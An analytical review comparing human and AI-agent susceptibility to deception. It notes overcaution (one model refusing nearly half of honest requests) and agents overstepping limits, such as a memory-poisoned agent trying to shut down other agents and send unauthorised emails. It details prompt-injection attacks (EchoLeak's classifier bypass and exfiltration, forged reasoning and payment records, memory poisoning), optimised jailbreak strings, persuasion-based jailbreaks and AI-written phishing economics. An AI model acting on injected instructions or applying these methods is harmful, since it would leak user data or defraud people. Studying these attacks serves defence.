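Schneier and Raghavan trace their drive-through worker's defences to instinct, social learning and job-specific training. Instinct makes people especially careful about anything high-stakes or irreversible, and emotions such as gratitude and anger lead them to reward cooperation and punish cheating. A worker can therefore weigh what a customer says against who the customer is and what the job allows.

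They argue that a model reduces all of this to similarity between texts. It doesn't build up defences by dealing with the same people repeatedly. It tends to answer when a worker would say she had to ask her boss. Its training favours pleasing the user and handling typical cases, whereas security depends on unusual ones. They mention a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request a human worker would have laughed at.

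Much of this list has little to do with the boundary between instructions and data. Schneier and Raghavan themselves describe overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and the failure to stop and check as an engineering deficiency. A developer can give an agent a record of past dealings with a supplier, or require it to ask before it pays. If such changes would remove the weakness, it is poor judgement of the sort OpenAI expects to improve, not a permanent flaw.

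In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Millière (2025) attributes the human advantage to people's ability to reason about conflicting norms. When being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, for example, a person can stop and consider which matters more in the situation. He argues that training gives models only shallow habits, so an attacker can frame a request to set one norm against another. He writes mainly about jailbreaks, and he bases his claims about people on psychology research, not on a test that gave people and models the same attacks.

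People often fail to stop and check, too. Willison reports a study in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to review the actions of a coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic says its auto mode would have blocked 89% of these actions. Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and clicking through routine approvals is very different from facing a stranger who asks for the money in the till. Still, the result shows how easily people can lose the reflex that Schneier and Raghavan describe when a task is dull.

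People also have no hard boundary between information and instructions. "The building is on fire" is a statement of fact, but people leave when they hear it. The claim of approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel-refund email isn't an order either, but a clerk will pay if they believe it. Legitimate work is also full of instructions from outsiders, such as the payment instructions on an invoice.

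Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that training a model to ignore outside instructions can make it worse at judging what it has permission to do. They tested SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model wrongly replied to 54.0% of emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. One explanation they suggest is that the training taught it to resist the wording of typical injections, which these emails didn't contain.

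A reader raised the same objection in the comments on Schneier's 2024 essay, asking whether anyone could trust a human assistant, since people can be tricked too. Schneier answered that what matters is how often people and models each make mistakes, and whether they make the same kinds. He wrote that people have "millennia of experience" with the mistakes of human assistants, while AI assistants are new and still changing.

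The objection refutes the broad claim that people have a boundary and models don't, but it doesn't refute a narrower one. A clerk may wrongly believe that an email came from the finance director, but she won't mistake the email for her employment contract or for a conclusion she reached a minute ago. A model receives the developer's rules, its own earlier reasoning and a stranger's email in one sequence, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that it tells them apart largely by style. People sometimes forget where they heard something, but an attacker can't add anything directly to a clerk's memory of the past five minutes.

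### Inputs that would not work on a person

Hidden text is the simplest attack that has no human counterpart. Attackers can also use invisible characters to hide the data they steal. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a phishing email led the assistant to collect sensitive information from the user's inbox. Copilot then hid the information in a link, using invisible characters, and prompted the user to click it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Invisible instructions exploit both the software and the model. Ordinary programming can ensure that the model receives the same text people see, but a model that follows hidden instructions may also follow visible ones.

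Machine-optimised strings exploit only language models. An attacker's program adds characters to a request, tries replacing them, and keeps the replacements that make the model more likely to comply. The result is typically gibberish. Pant and colleagues point to published strings that add nothing to the meaning of a harmful request but make several models comply when they would otherwise refuse. The method also works against models trained to keep instructions and data apart. On one benchmark that Narisetty and colleagues cite, optimised strings succeeded almost every time against a defence called StruQ and 88% of the time against another called SecAlign. The most powerful versions of the search need access to a model's internal workings, and nobody can run such a search on a person.

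An attacker can also forge the record of a conversation. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates this with Varda, a fictional AI travel agent whose instructions forbid it to confirm a booking unless the conversation contains a successful payment. The attacker learns this rule and the format of a payment record by asking questions and studying the refusals. He then inserts a fake payment result into the conversation, and Varda issues the ticket. A fraudster can show a human agent a forged receipt, but he can't give her a false memory of taking the money. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often the attack works. The remedy is conventional, since the booking software should verify the payment itself.

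Forged reasoning, the most successful strategy in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, takes this further. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the researchers added false reasoning in the model's own style, success rose to between 56% and 70%. In tests with harmful requests, the quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. Rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's style cut success from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have treated the forgeries as their own earlier conclusions.

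Some attacks last longer than one conversation. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" and link to it from its memory file. The document was on a website where outsiders could edit it. Someone later added "holidays" on which the agent was to behave in certain ways, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. People can be persuaded in similar ways, but the software made the attack worse by letting an outsider rewrite part of what the agent would later read as its own memory. Attackers can also plant malicious text in a model's training data. This resembles slipping errors into a textbook, except that every copy of the model carries the result.

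### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) combined a weakness in the model with several faults in the software around it. Researchers at the security company Aim found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mail, files and chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the researchers disclosed the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both published details on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

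In the EchoLeak attack, the attacker only had to send an employee an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. Copilot retrieves material relevant to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote a long email divided into guides to subjects such as staff leave and onboarding, and repeated the same instructions in every part. A question about any of those subjects could then bring some of the email into Copilot's input.

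Microsoft used a classifier to screen out prompt injections. The email got past it because the researchers wrote the instructions as if for the employee and never mentioned AI. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software placed part of the email beside the company's own material. The model then followed the instructions to take the most sensitive information available and build it into a web address on the attacker's server.

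The researchers still had to get the information out of the company. Copilot's software removed outside links from answers but recognised only the usual link format, so they used a less common one. They had Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically, so the user did not have to click anything. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received. The request therefore passed through Teams to the attacker's server, carrying the stolen data. The researchers had also written in the email that its "recipient" must never mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the answer.

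EchoLeak depended on the model's weakness at one step, when Copilot acted on a stranger's email while answering an employee's question. Most of the other steps relied on conventional programming errors, and the data would have stayed inside the company if Microsoft's software had blocked every route out. The classifier's failure fits OpenAI's view best, because the email got past it by resembling ordinary correspondence. An employee who read the email might well have balked at collecting company secrets and putting them in a web address, but the attack worked without her reading it.

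People who studied the flaw described it in terms from older kinds of computer security. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to act for it, the problem Hardy called the confused deputy. Microsoft officially describes it as "AI command injection", as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral recommend a "hard separation" between trusted and untrusted content, for example by putting outside text between tags and telling the model not to obey it. This illustrates David C's worry about borrowed remedies. Such tags may make an attack less likely to work, but Ye and colleagues' experiments give little reason to call the separation hard.

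### Where the faults lay in 2026

Later attacks also combine faults in the model with faults in the software. Researchers demonstrated all five attacks in the table. Willison describes the first four, and Constantin (2026) describes the last in *AI agent security*.

| Target and date | What the attacker supplied | The model's part | The surrounding software's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Word, July | Hidden text in a document | Followed the text and copied it into the new document | Gave the model text that readers could not see |
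| Claude's web-page tool, July | A page that only Claude saw | Believed a story about logging in and spelled out private details by following links | Let the model follow any link on a page it had already opened |
| Superhuman's email assistant, January | An email in the user's inbox | Followed instructions while summarising mail | Allowed images from a Google site where the attacker had a form that recorded data |
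| Claude Code, August | An archive containing a disguised program file | Overlooked the danger, but obeyed no planted instruction | Ran the file in an environment where it could do harm |
| Claude for Chrome, July | A fake click from another browser extension | None | Did not check whether the user had really clicked |

The Word attack depends most on the model. Each new document can carry the hidden instructions into the next one, even when the attacker's original is no longer present. Håkon Måløy, who discovered it, gave Microsoft 144 days before publishing, and Willison reports that no fix yet covers the whole class of attack.

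The attack on Claude's web-page tool got past one rule outside the model and was stopped by a stricter one. To stop data leaking through web addresses, Anthropic had let the tool open only addresses that came from the user, from a search or from a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site which claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users by following links one letter at a time. The sequence of links spelled out the user's name, and he also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then barred the tool from following links on pages it had opened, which closed the leak but left the model just as likely to act on false claims.

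One attack on Claude for Chrome would have worked even if the model resisted every injection. The extension has nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's mail or calendar, and it starts one when the user clicks. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. Constantin presents this as one of four attacks that share a single flaw. It broadly resembles the others because the system failed to check who had given the command, but here the model received a real command from its own software. The fix is an ordinary check that the click came from the user.

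Specialists find some cases hard to classify. In the attack on Claude Code that Johann Rehberger found, the agent unpacks an archive and runs a routine command, which loads the attacker's file in place of a standard component with the same name. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time. Willison first called it prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. He now calls it a "confused environment" attack. A human programmer who unpacked the same archive and ran the same command would also have run the attacker's code.

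## The case that AI mainly makes deceiving people cheaper

OpenAI and David C disagree about why attackers can mislead AI agents. A third view is that the more important change is in attacks on people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that people are as easy to exploit as they were 20 years ago, while the tools for exploiting them keep improving. Bruce Schneier, a co-author, also believes that models have a flaw of their own.

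The argument is mainly about labour. To deceive someone with a tailored message, an attacker has to find out about them, write something that fits, and answer if they reply. This takes time, so attackers have tended to send the same crude message to everyone and save the careful work for valuable targets. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) cites a 2023 report by Barracuda Networks, a company that sells email security. According to the report, spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. If software can do the careful work for a few cents, it becomes worthwhile to send tailored messages to less valuable targets too.

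### Researching a target and writing the email

Early language models wrote good phishing emails, though not as good as the ones people wrote. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding et al., 2023) tested both kinds on 112 people. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, up to 44% of recipients clicked the link when GPT-4 had written the email, and up to 79% when people had written it using psychological techniques.

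In the 2024 study, the researchers tested software that could search the web for information about a person, write a profile, and compose and send an email without human help. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. Participants expected targeted marketing emails but did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. The control group received an ordinary spam email, edited until mail programs stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked. Human experts wrote the email for the second group, and 54% clicked. The software worked alone for the third group, and 54% clicked again. For the fourth group, a person could correct the software's work, and 56% clicked.

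The software's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the people it researched, and 4% of the profiles described the wrong person. Doing the same research and writing by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, while the software did it for about four cents per person.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that AI tailors emails as well as an expert does. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering research jobs to students of any subject. The software wrote a separate email to each person, and its click rate was no higher. The groups were also so small that two more clicks would have raised a group's rate by about eight percentage points. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version of the study and reports the same click rates, so its later date doesn't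 make it a test of newer models.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of its regular training against phishing. By searching for email addresses, they found public information about 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees. Small language models on the researchers' own hardware turned the search results into profiles and wrote personalised emails to 3,310 people. A senior researcher used the same information to write to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The other employees, the comparison group, received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o.

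About 10% of recipients clicked on the AI's personalised emails, 24% on the handmade ones, and 4% on each of the generic ones. Among employees with public information online, 330 of 3,177 clicked on an AI-personalised email (10.4%), compared with 32 of 547 on a generic one (5.9%). On those figures, AI personalisation less than doubled the click rate. Czybik and colleagues conclude that it "almost triples" the rate, but most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and they clicked on generic emails less often than colleagues who had some.

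The handmade emails still did more than twice as well as the AI-written ones. A real attacker might narrow that gap by using a stronger model, since ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a small trial. The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, which probably lowered all the rates.

More information about a target did not always help. In Braunschweig, 12.7% of the people with the shortest profiles clicked on the AI's emails, compared with 6.3% of those with the longest. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and strayed from the subject, so the emails contained fewer recognisable details. People with long profiles may also be warier, although they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than others.

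Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, studied which details make phishing emails more persuasive. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, a coworker and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each person phishing emails at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace, while the highest added the person's name, duties, coworker and project. Across 1,436 ratings, the odds of someone saying they would open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest.

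Details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to an email made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers may differ from what they would do with a full inbox. They had also supplied the facts themselves, whereas an attacker would have to find them and get them right.

Fluent writing, probably the most obvious thing AI offers a fraudster, brought no advantage by itself in Braunschweig, where the generic email from GPT-4o did no better than the one a person had written. It should help more when a criminal doesn't know the victim's language. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) claim that models have removed the language barrier to international fraud, but they tested only English. Czybik and colleagues used software to guess whether each person preferred English or the local language, but did not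 compare click rates between the two.

### Keeping up a conversation

Many frauds need more than one message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide the best evidence on how AI performs in longer exchanges. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people, and published their plans before collecting data. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

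In three of the experiments, the persuader tried to change someone's mind about a British policy question, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the questions and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control chat did on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

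The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This fits the view that AI makes an old method cheaper. The AI could produce more factual claims in the same conversation, so it did not need to understand people better than the debaters did.

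For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers, at £140 an hour, from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group that had a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is much more certain.

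Some of this carries over to fraud. The AI was a stranger communicating by text, as many fraudsters are, and a typical donation conversation took only ten minutes. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

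But the participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time, whereas a fraudster first has to get a reply. They were deciding what to do with a pound they had just received, and any donation went to a well-known charity. People have far more reason to stop and check when a stranger asks for their savings. The experiment also prevented the canvassers from pasting in prepared text, which a human fraudster would do freely. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they no longer detected an effect from either the AI or the canvassers, but a fraudster may need only one quick payment.

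The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often an AI fraudster would succeed, and more about what the attempt would cost. A canvasser can hold only a few conversations at once, while software can run as many as its operator can pay for. Heiding and Lermen argue that models can also build trust over days or weeks, but they did not measure this. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage (2025) simulated multi-turn conversations with modelled victims, so the results can't establish how real people would respond.

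Criminals use language models to deceive people. Heiding and Lermen collaborated with Reuters journalists, one of whom documented people being held in scam factories in Southeast Asia and forced to use the models on targets. This suggests that such frauds require a lot of labour and that models had not yet replaced it, since gangs were still abducting people to do the work.

### Why small targets become worth attacking

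A simple calculation explains why cost matters so much. Suppose an attack on one person succeeds with probability *p*, brings in *G* dollars when it succeeds, and costs *c* dollars to attempt. Then

expected profit per target = *pG* − *c*

and the attack is worth making only if *G* is greater than *c*/*p*.

Suppose an attacker values their time at $18 an hour and spends seven minutes tailoring each email by hand, as the researcher in Braunschweig did. Each email then costs $2.10. Software does the same job for $0.03, roughly what Czybik and colleagues paid. If one recipient in 500 loses money with either method, the attacker profits only when each victim loses more than $1,050 by hand, or more than $15 with software. Software therefore makes it profitable to attack people who have only a few hundred dollars to lose, even though they are no easier to deceive.

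The handmade emails in Braunschweig got more clicks, so a more realistic example would use different success rates for the two methods. If one in 50 people who click loses money, the study's click rates give a success rate of 0.2% for software and 0.484% by hand. The table shows the expected profit per target under each assumption.

| Loss per victim | By hand, if 0.2% succeed | By hand, if 0.484% succeed | Software, if 0.2% succeed |
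|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$1.90 | −$1.62 | $0.17 |
| $500 | −$1.10 | $0.32 | $0.97 |
| $5,000 | $7.90 | $22.10 | $9.97 |

A victim worth $100 is profitable only if software writes the emails. When a victim is worth $5,000, an attacker who can write better emails by hand earns more per target that way. On these numbers, AI makes targets of many people who were previously too poor to be worth attacking, but skilled criminals still have a reason to write to the richest targets by hand. They might switch to software if they had more rich targets than hours to write to them.

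Heiding and colleagues' 2024 estimate follows the same logic. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payment and that each payment would be worth $136. Emails from their experts and from their software would then bring in almost the same amount, about $1.73 and $1.72 per target. But they counted half an hour of an expert's time for each email, compared with one minute for the software. At the average Russian wage, which they used for an attacker in a low-wage country, the attacker would lose about $1.01 per target with an expert and make about $1.58 with the software. They estimated that the software would cost $16,120 to develop, so an attacker would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that.

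This estimate exaggerates the software's advantage in one respect. The experts got their 54% click rate with one email sent to about 25 people, so half an hour of work comes to little more than a minute per target. At that labor cost, the experts would have been about as profitable as the software. The software saves money when an attacker can't find a group of people with enough in common for one email to suit them all.

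### A click is not a loss

All of these phishing experiments measured only clicks or stated intentions to click. After clicking, a victim may still have to enter a password, get through a second login check or approve a payment. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many clicks lead to a loss, so they used the 2.35% rate from legitimate online marketing. The number of people an attacker would have to target to recover the development cost ranged from 54,123 at marketing's lowest rate to 2,859 at its highest. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

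That omission could matter more than the cost of the email. Suppose an attacker has to spend $5 worth of time on each person who clicks. If 10% of targets click, that adds an average of $0.50 per target, compared with $0.03 for the email. AI makes such a fraud much cheaper overall only if it can also handle the later stages, which is why the evidence on conversation matters.

People who click a link in a deceptive email don't necessarily lose money, as Heiding and Lermen's study of older people shows. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people clicked. Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", but the link only took them to an explanation of the study. One of the 12, a retired doctor aged 85, said he had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The study had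 no control group, so it can't show whether human-written emails would have done better or worse.

A reader commenting on *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a summary of the 2024 experiment on the forum LessWrong, argued that if AI makes phishing so profitable, criminals should be using it heavily. The reply was that it was "just a matter of time". Loss totals alone don't show whether criminals already are. For example, the FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite put reported losses to online fraud among Americans aged 60 and over at nearly $4.9 billion in 2024, but they cover fraud with and without AI.

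### Filters and banks

Defenders can use AI too. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails, and it detected 97.25% of them. It also raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

An effective filter, even an imperfect one, could restore much of the protection that people with little money used to get from the cost of labour. If it stopped 97.25% of emails, only about one in 36 would arrive, and the smallest loss that makes the software profitable in the invented example would rise from $15 to about $545.

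Existing filters may be much weaker. Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial spam filter, and it flagged one. They think a filter could catch a campaign that reused sender names, but an attacker can change those. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can use the same models as defenders, so they can keep revising an email until it passes.

A bank can intervene later, as the retired doctor's bank did. It can examine the payment and the receiving account, which an attacker can't disguise by rewriting an email. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of Czybik's team work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit the damage in advance.

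### Imitating someone the victim knows

Labour costs explain less about the imitation of a particular person's voice or face. All the experiments described above used text, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. A fake voice or face probably helps a fraudster more by making the victim think they recognise the speaker than by making an argument more persuasive.

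The best-known example is a fraud against the British engineering company Arup in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing but was reassured after joining a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

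The written pretext was an old one, a senior executive asking for secrecy, and the employee was suspicious enough to want more evidence, which the attackers supplied. AI has weakened a check that people reasonably relied on, which is a larger change than making emails cheaper. Someone who thinks AI mainly lowers costs could say that this fraud, too, has merely become affordable, because a gang could in principle always have hired actors and make-up artists to impersonate a company's managers. But that would have been so expensive and unreliable that employees had little reason to doubt a group of colleagues they could see and hear.

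Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, so they may have done little live imitation. A fake that could convincingly answer unexpected questions would also prevent employees from exposing an impostor by asking about something that had happened at work.

Out-of-band verification, a conventional safeguard, could still have prevented the Arup fraud. The employee treated the video conference as confirmation of the message, but the attackers controlled both.

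## Whether persuasion works on models as it does on people

The Arup employee paid because familiar faces seemed to confirm an executive's request. An agent that pays an impostor may seem to have trusted someone in the same way, and some researchers explain such failures with the psychology of human persuasion. OpenAI's argument for protecting agents like staff requires only that agents and people fail in similar ways. People and models would share a weakness only if the same cues influenced both to a similar degree and for related reasons.

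### Seven principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups ways of persuading people under seven principles. Three are authority, liking and scarcity. The other four are reciprocity (the pull to return a favour), commitment (the pull to act consistently with an earlier agreement), social proof (the influence of what other people do) and unity (the influence of a shared identity, such as belonging to the same family). He co-authored two large experiments that tested all seven on language models.

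In the pilot study of *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse both. Across 28,000 conversations, it complied with 33.3% of the control requests and 72.0% of those that used one of the persuasion principles.

The larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026), tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six controlled substances, which the researchers chose so that the models neither always refused nor always complied. For each persuasion principle, they wrote two prompts of similar length and tone, only one of which used the principle.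 They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied in 35.3% of conversations without a persuasion principle and 51.3% of those with one.

| Principle | Pilot, request for an insult | 2026 study, controlled substances |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
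| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

The matched control prompts show how much each cue adds. The models complied 76% of the time after an appeal to social proof and 57% of the time without it, so the appeal added 19 percentage points. Each figure in the 2026 column comes from 9,000 conversations, so random variation in the models' answers hardly affects it.

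The study used only one pair of prompts for each principle, however, so repeating them measures the effect of those particular sentences very precisely but the effect of the principle only roughly. Scarcity raised compliance with the pilot's insult requests by 72 percentage points and compliance in the later study by nine. Meincke and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking of the principles.

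Some of the prompt pairs also don't much resemble persuading a person. For scarcity, both prompts imitated a structured data request to a computer service, and one included a sign that the service was about to restart. For commitment, the control prompt asked about the controlled substance directly, while the other version first asked about an easier one and got a full answer. That answer may have worked like a commitment, but models also tend to continue patterns in their input, so one full answer may simply have made another more likely. Commitment produced by far the largest gain, and without it the average gain falls from about 16 points to 12.

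Reasoning may partly explain the newer models' smaller gain, since their reasoning sometimes identified the tactic. In one case it included the remark that the user was trying to "butter me up". But the models, requests and prompts all changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from reasoning. The gain was consistent, though, appearing in all 21 combinations of model and principle and reaching statistical significance in 19.

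Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models respond to social cues as people do, although the researchers think they lack experience and understanding. They don't know exactly why it happens, but their preferred explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and keep their word. Developers then train the models further on ratings from people, who tend to reward polite and cooperative answers.

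The researchers did not put the same requests to people, so their statement that models respond "the way humans do" relies on earlier research in which people faced different requests. Because the conversations were also jailbreaks, they did not test whether a model would misuse someone else's access. Testing that would require an agent with a job and limits on what it may do.

### An agreement that did not cover the request

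Boots ran 1,260 simulated exchanges of this kind. In each, a coordinating agent prepared a short brief about an event or a resource, with help from other agents. One of the other agents was an adversary whose goal was to get the coordinator to release the brief outside the organisation without the user's approval. All the agents, including the adversary, ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

The main experiment tested appeals to an earlier commitment. In 60 matched pairs of exchanges, the coordinator first agreed to prepare a brief and have the evidence reviewed. The adversary later proposed releasing the brief, and in one exchange of each pair also cited the earlier agreement as a reason. The coordinator asked for an unauthorised release in 26 of the 60 exchanges without this appeal (43.3%) and 58 of the 60 with it (96.7%). The facts in the brief were properly supported in both versions,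 so the appeal changed the coordinator's release requests but not its use of evidence.

This is a cleaner test of commitment than Meincke and colleagues' pair, because both of its versions include the agreement. But the appeal replaced a sentence asking the coordinator to review the proposal "on its merits", so some of the difference may come from removing that request to think.

Another of Boots's results fits poorly with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. When Boots left out the earlier agreement, the coordinator asked for the unauthorised release in all 60 exchanges. An agreement on its own was therefore associated with fewer violations, and the appeal brought the rate back up. Boots cautions that the exchanges without an agreement differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

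The tests of authority are less informative. The adversary made each request both with and without claiming an official role, such as verification coordinator. The coordinator never marked an unsupported fact as verified, in 60 exchanges with the claim and 60 without it. It went along with an unapproved release in all 60 exchanges of each version. Because compliance was already 100% without the claim, the release test could not have detected an increase due to authority. The verification test could have detected an increase and did not, but zero in 60 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 5%.

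Boots also tested two ways of helping the coordinator in 80 matched sets of exchanges. Without help, the coordinator asked for an unauthorised release in 47.5% of the attacks. The rate rose to 76.25% when the software showed it where each claim came from. It fell to 15% when the software supplied the results of checks on the evidence and told the coordinator to compare each action with the user's permission. The coordinator still completed every legitimate task in both conditions. Boots can't explain why information about sources increased the rate, but the adversary had never lied about its identity, so the coordinator already knew who was asking. It needed to work out whether the user had allowed the release. A separate software check blocked every unauthorised release the coordinator asked for.

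Boots notes that without a human comparison group the size of the effect can't be compared with its size in people.

### Frauds that take many messages

Boots's adversary sent only a few messages, whereas a confidence trick can go on for days. The benchmark SEA, by He and colleagues, comes closer to a confidence trick. GPT-5.4 pretends to be someone the user knows and tries to talk the user's personal agent into sending money or revealing passwords. The agent can operate more than 30 simulated applications, including banks, chat services and a password manager. The attacker follows one of 320 scripts, half in Chinese and half in English, which the researchers based on real frauds and checked with anti-fraud specialists.

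The scripts have four levels of difficulty:

| Level | What the attacker knows | What happens if the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Relatives answer and deny the story |
| 2 | Names and basic family details | Relatives answer and deny the story |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as past payments and health information | Nobody can be reached |
| 4 | The same detailed records | Accomplices answer and confirm the story |

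Across the Chinese scripts, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of tasks and against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 84.3%. Nine other models fell between them. The English results, which exclude GPT-6, ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

The successful methods were familiar. In one script, someone posing as the user's mother says his father is in hospital and asks for $50 for parking and food, then for money for a prescription, a taxi and the hospital's fee. He and colleagues found that agents often judged each request separately and missed the growing total. A person who has already paid for the parking can make the same mistake.

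Scripts written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for scripts written by the best of three models. The models' scripts tended to ask for large sums immediately, with little emotional appeal. This result is good evidence that models and people respond similarly to persuasion, because techniques that fraudsters developed on people also worked on a model. The comparison is imperfect because the models' scripts also mentioned facts that weren't in the user's records, which would weaken an attack on anyone.

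The agents' standard instructions said they "MUST verify" suspicious requests through independent channels, but they checked only about one in seven of the points they could have checked. Even when an agent did check, accomplices could deceive it. In one English conversation at the fourth level, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five of the people or services available, received false confirmation, and sent $6,550 in six payments.

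Attack success rates rose sharply at the third level, where agents could no longer check the attacker's story. He and colleagues conclude that the ability to check is the main defence. But the third level also gives the attacker more information and a longer script, with five to eight requests instead of one to three, and each extra request is another chance to succeed. Losing the ability to check would also have made little difference to agents that rarely checked anything.

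A low attack success rate did not always mean good judgement. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of honest requests in Chinese and completed only 27.5%. At the other extreme, Seed-2.0 completed every honest request without checking any, and attackers succeeded in 79.4% of its tasks. Kimi-2.5 did better than a simple trade-off between safety and usefulness would predict, completing 95% of honest requests while attackers succeeded in 36.2% of its tasks. But it checked none of the honest requests before acting. Those requests carried no urgency or pressure, so it may have been responding more to the tone of the messages than to their truth.

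### Whether resisting lies and resisting commands are separate abilities

In SEA's other set of runs, the attacker added injected commands to the false story. Most models became easier to attack, but a few, such as Opus 4.6, became harder. He et al. therefore treat defence against social engineering and defence against technical attacks as independent abilities. If they are independent, it would be a mistake to call both failures gullibility.

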